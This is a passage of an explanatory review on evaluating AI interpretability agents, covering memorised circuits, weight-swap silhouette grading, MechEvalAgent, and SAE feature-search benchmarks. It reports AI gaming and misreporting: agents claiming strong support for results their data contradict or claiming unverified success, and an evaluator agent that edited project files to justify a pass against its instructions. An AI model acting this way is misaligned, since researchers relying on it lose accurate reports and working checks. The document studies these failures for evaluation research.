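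Haklay and colleagues then prompted Claude to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments. It correctly listed the three main Name Mover Heads, all four S-Inhibition Heads and all four Induction Heads, along with their roles. It also wrongly added two heads to the Duplicate Token class. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorized the circuit too. An explanation that matches the published one is therefore weak evidence that an agent discovered anything.

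Memorisation was hard to spot from the agent's work because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, and it still made mistakes. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude didn't recall the paper but could guess a similar algorithm without any experiments.

The researchers mixed the real results with randomly shuffled ones to see how much the experiments mattered. Accuracy on the name task fell substantially only when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. If Claude had relied on memory alone, even completely shuffled results should have lowered accuracy only a little, so it was using the evidence to some extent. Accuracy could have stayed stable with fewer shuffled results because Claude filled in gaps from memory or because it found the real pattern despite them.

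The published explanations aren't always reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 of the language model Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the label would have scored lower, even though it might have been right.

### Grading without a published answer

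*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes an evaluation that doesn't need expert explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, the researchers replaced one head's query and key weights (KQ), which determine where it attends, with the other's. They separately did the same for the value and output weights (OV), which determine what it writes. The distance between the heads is

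$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much each swap changes the model's next-token probabilities.

An agent's explanation sorts heads into groups with a shared role. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

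$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.4$ scores 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

For the name task in GPT-2 small, the published groups had an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the agent's groups and −0.28 for random groups. In four of the five circuits tested, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published ones. In the fifth, the circuit for the name task in Pythia-160M, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

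This method can help choose between several runs of the same agent, but it grades only the grouping. If an agent swapped the descriptions of the Name Mover and Induction Heads, every score would stay the same. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test the content of descriptions that agents wrote for individual neurons, including by using a description to simulate the neuron's activity. Simulation can show that a description is wrong about when a neuron is active, but testing a claim about how later components use the neuron would still need an intervention.

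### Checking written claims against the code

A well-planned experiment doesn't help if the final report misdescribes it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent to check interpretability research by reading and running its code. They tested it on 30 projects: ten in which agents replicated published work, ten in which agents investigated open questions, and ten by human researchers.

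MechEvalAgent divides the evaluation among several agents, each with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Some compare the report with the plan, the code and the results. Another reruns the experiments without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the published numbers. Others check whether the findings hold for a new model or new data, and whether the method works on a related task.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, mostly because their claims, code and results didn't match. In one replication of the name task, the research agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, even though its circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so on average the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published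 conclusion.

Other problems were visible only in the code. In a project on acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that its code had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so the agent hadn't exaggerated the result, but it had misdescribed the experiment. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, which contradicted the claim that the circuit was important.

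Human reviewers using the same checklists found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the reviewers had missed. It usually took under half an hour to review an agent's project and about an hour to review a human's, while the human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code or showed it only the report, its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

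Some of the 51 extra problems may not be real errors. Each project had only one reviewer, who was one of the paper's own authors. Some disagreements were about the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. MechEvalAgent also ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. If each run wrongly flagged a sound item 5% of the time, independently of the others, three runs would flag it 14% of the time. However, the reviewers rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5.

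In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. It also missed 20 problems that people found. In one case, a report gave +0.13 as a neuron's average effect across several tasks, but the number came from a single translation task.

Planting known errors would measure more clearly how well such evaluators work. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) takes 50 claims from a research agent's report, corrupts 25 of them and counts how many of the corrupted claims the auditor catches. That test isn't specific to interpretability, but someone could do the same with circuit accounts, for example by changing "attends to all tokens equally" to "attends mostly to x".

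### Agents from the second half of 2026

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent agents in September on a narrower problem. Each agent had to search 131,072 learned features of the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. The agents could write sentences and see how strongly each feature responded. Features chosen by experts scored 98.9 out of 100 for responding to the concept and not to similar texts, and those chosen by the best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.9.

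Tan and colleagues also added each chosen feature to the model's activations to see whether the model would then write about the concept, or in the right language. The best agent, Grok 4.6, scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. This confirms that a feature that responds to the right texts may have little influence on the output. It isn't a fair measure of how well agents run causal tests, because the agents could see only activations while choosing features and couldn't try the intervention.

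The agents were often good at designing comparisons. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature that represents cats and found a candidate that responded to sentences about them. It then tested the candidate on phrases such as "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that it responded to the letters "cat", and rejected it.

The agents were less reliable at interpreting results, and sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right comparison. The same model, searching for a Portuguese feature, wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). Another agent, GLM-5.2, wanted a feature for clinical symptoms and tested one on a medical history that contained no symptoms. The feature responded strongly, but the agent dismissed the response as negligible.

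Agents also struggle to choose the right level of detail. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to group and label the features in attribution graphs. The labels were useful in general, but on arithmetic they were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. A single label such as "addition" would merge the separate pathways for the last digit and the rough size of the sum, so a test based on that label couldn't distinguish them.

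*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole process, using separate agents to propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and decide what to revise. The verifying agent also checks whether a conclusion holds when the method, dataset or model changes. In one study, the system tested a prompt saying that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. It reported that different attention heads in the language model Pythia-1B handle questions about the real location and questions about James's belief. Setting three heads to zero cut accuracy on the real location from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%.

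Those figures fit both the proposed account and a simpler one. The three heads may help the model recall the fact, and without them it may repeat whatever place the prompt mentions. It would then get the real location wrong and James's belief right, even with no mechanism specific to beliefs. A prompt that mentions Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone could distinguish the two accounts.

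*Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that agents can also defend a mechanism that their own data contradict. Stricter procedures may help more than better instructions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that worked from a prompt alone and claimed success on all eight tasks, although none of the results passed verification. Claimed and verified success matched only when the system required verification before accepting a claim.
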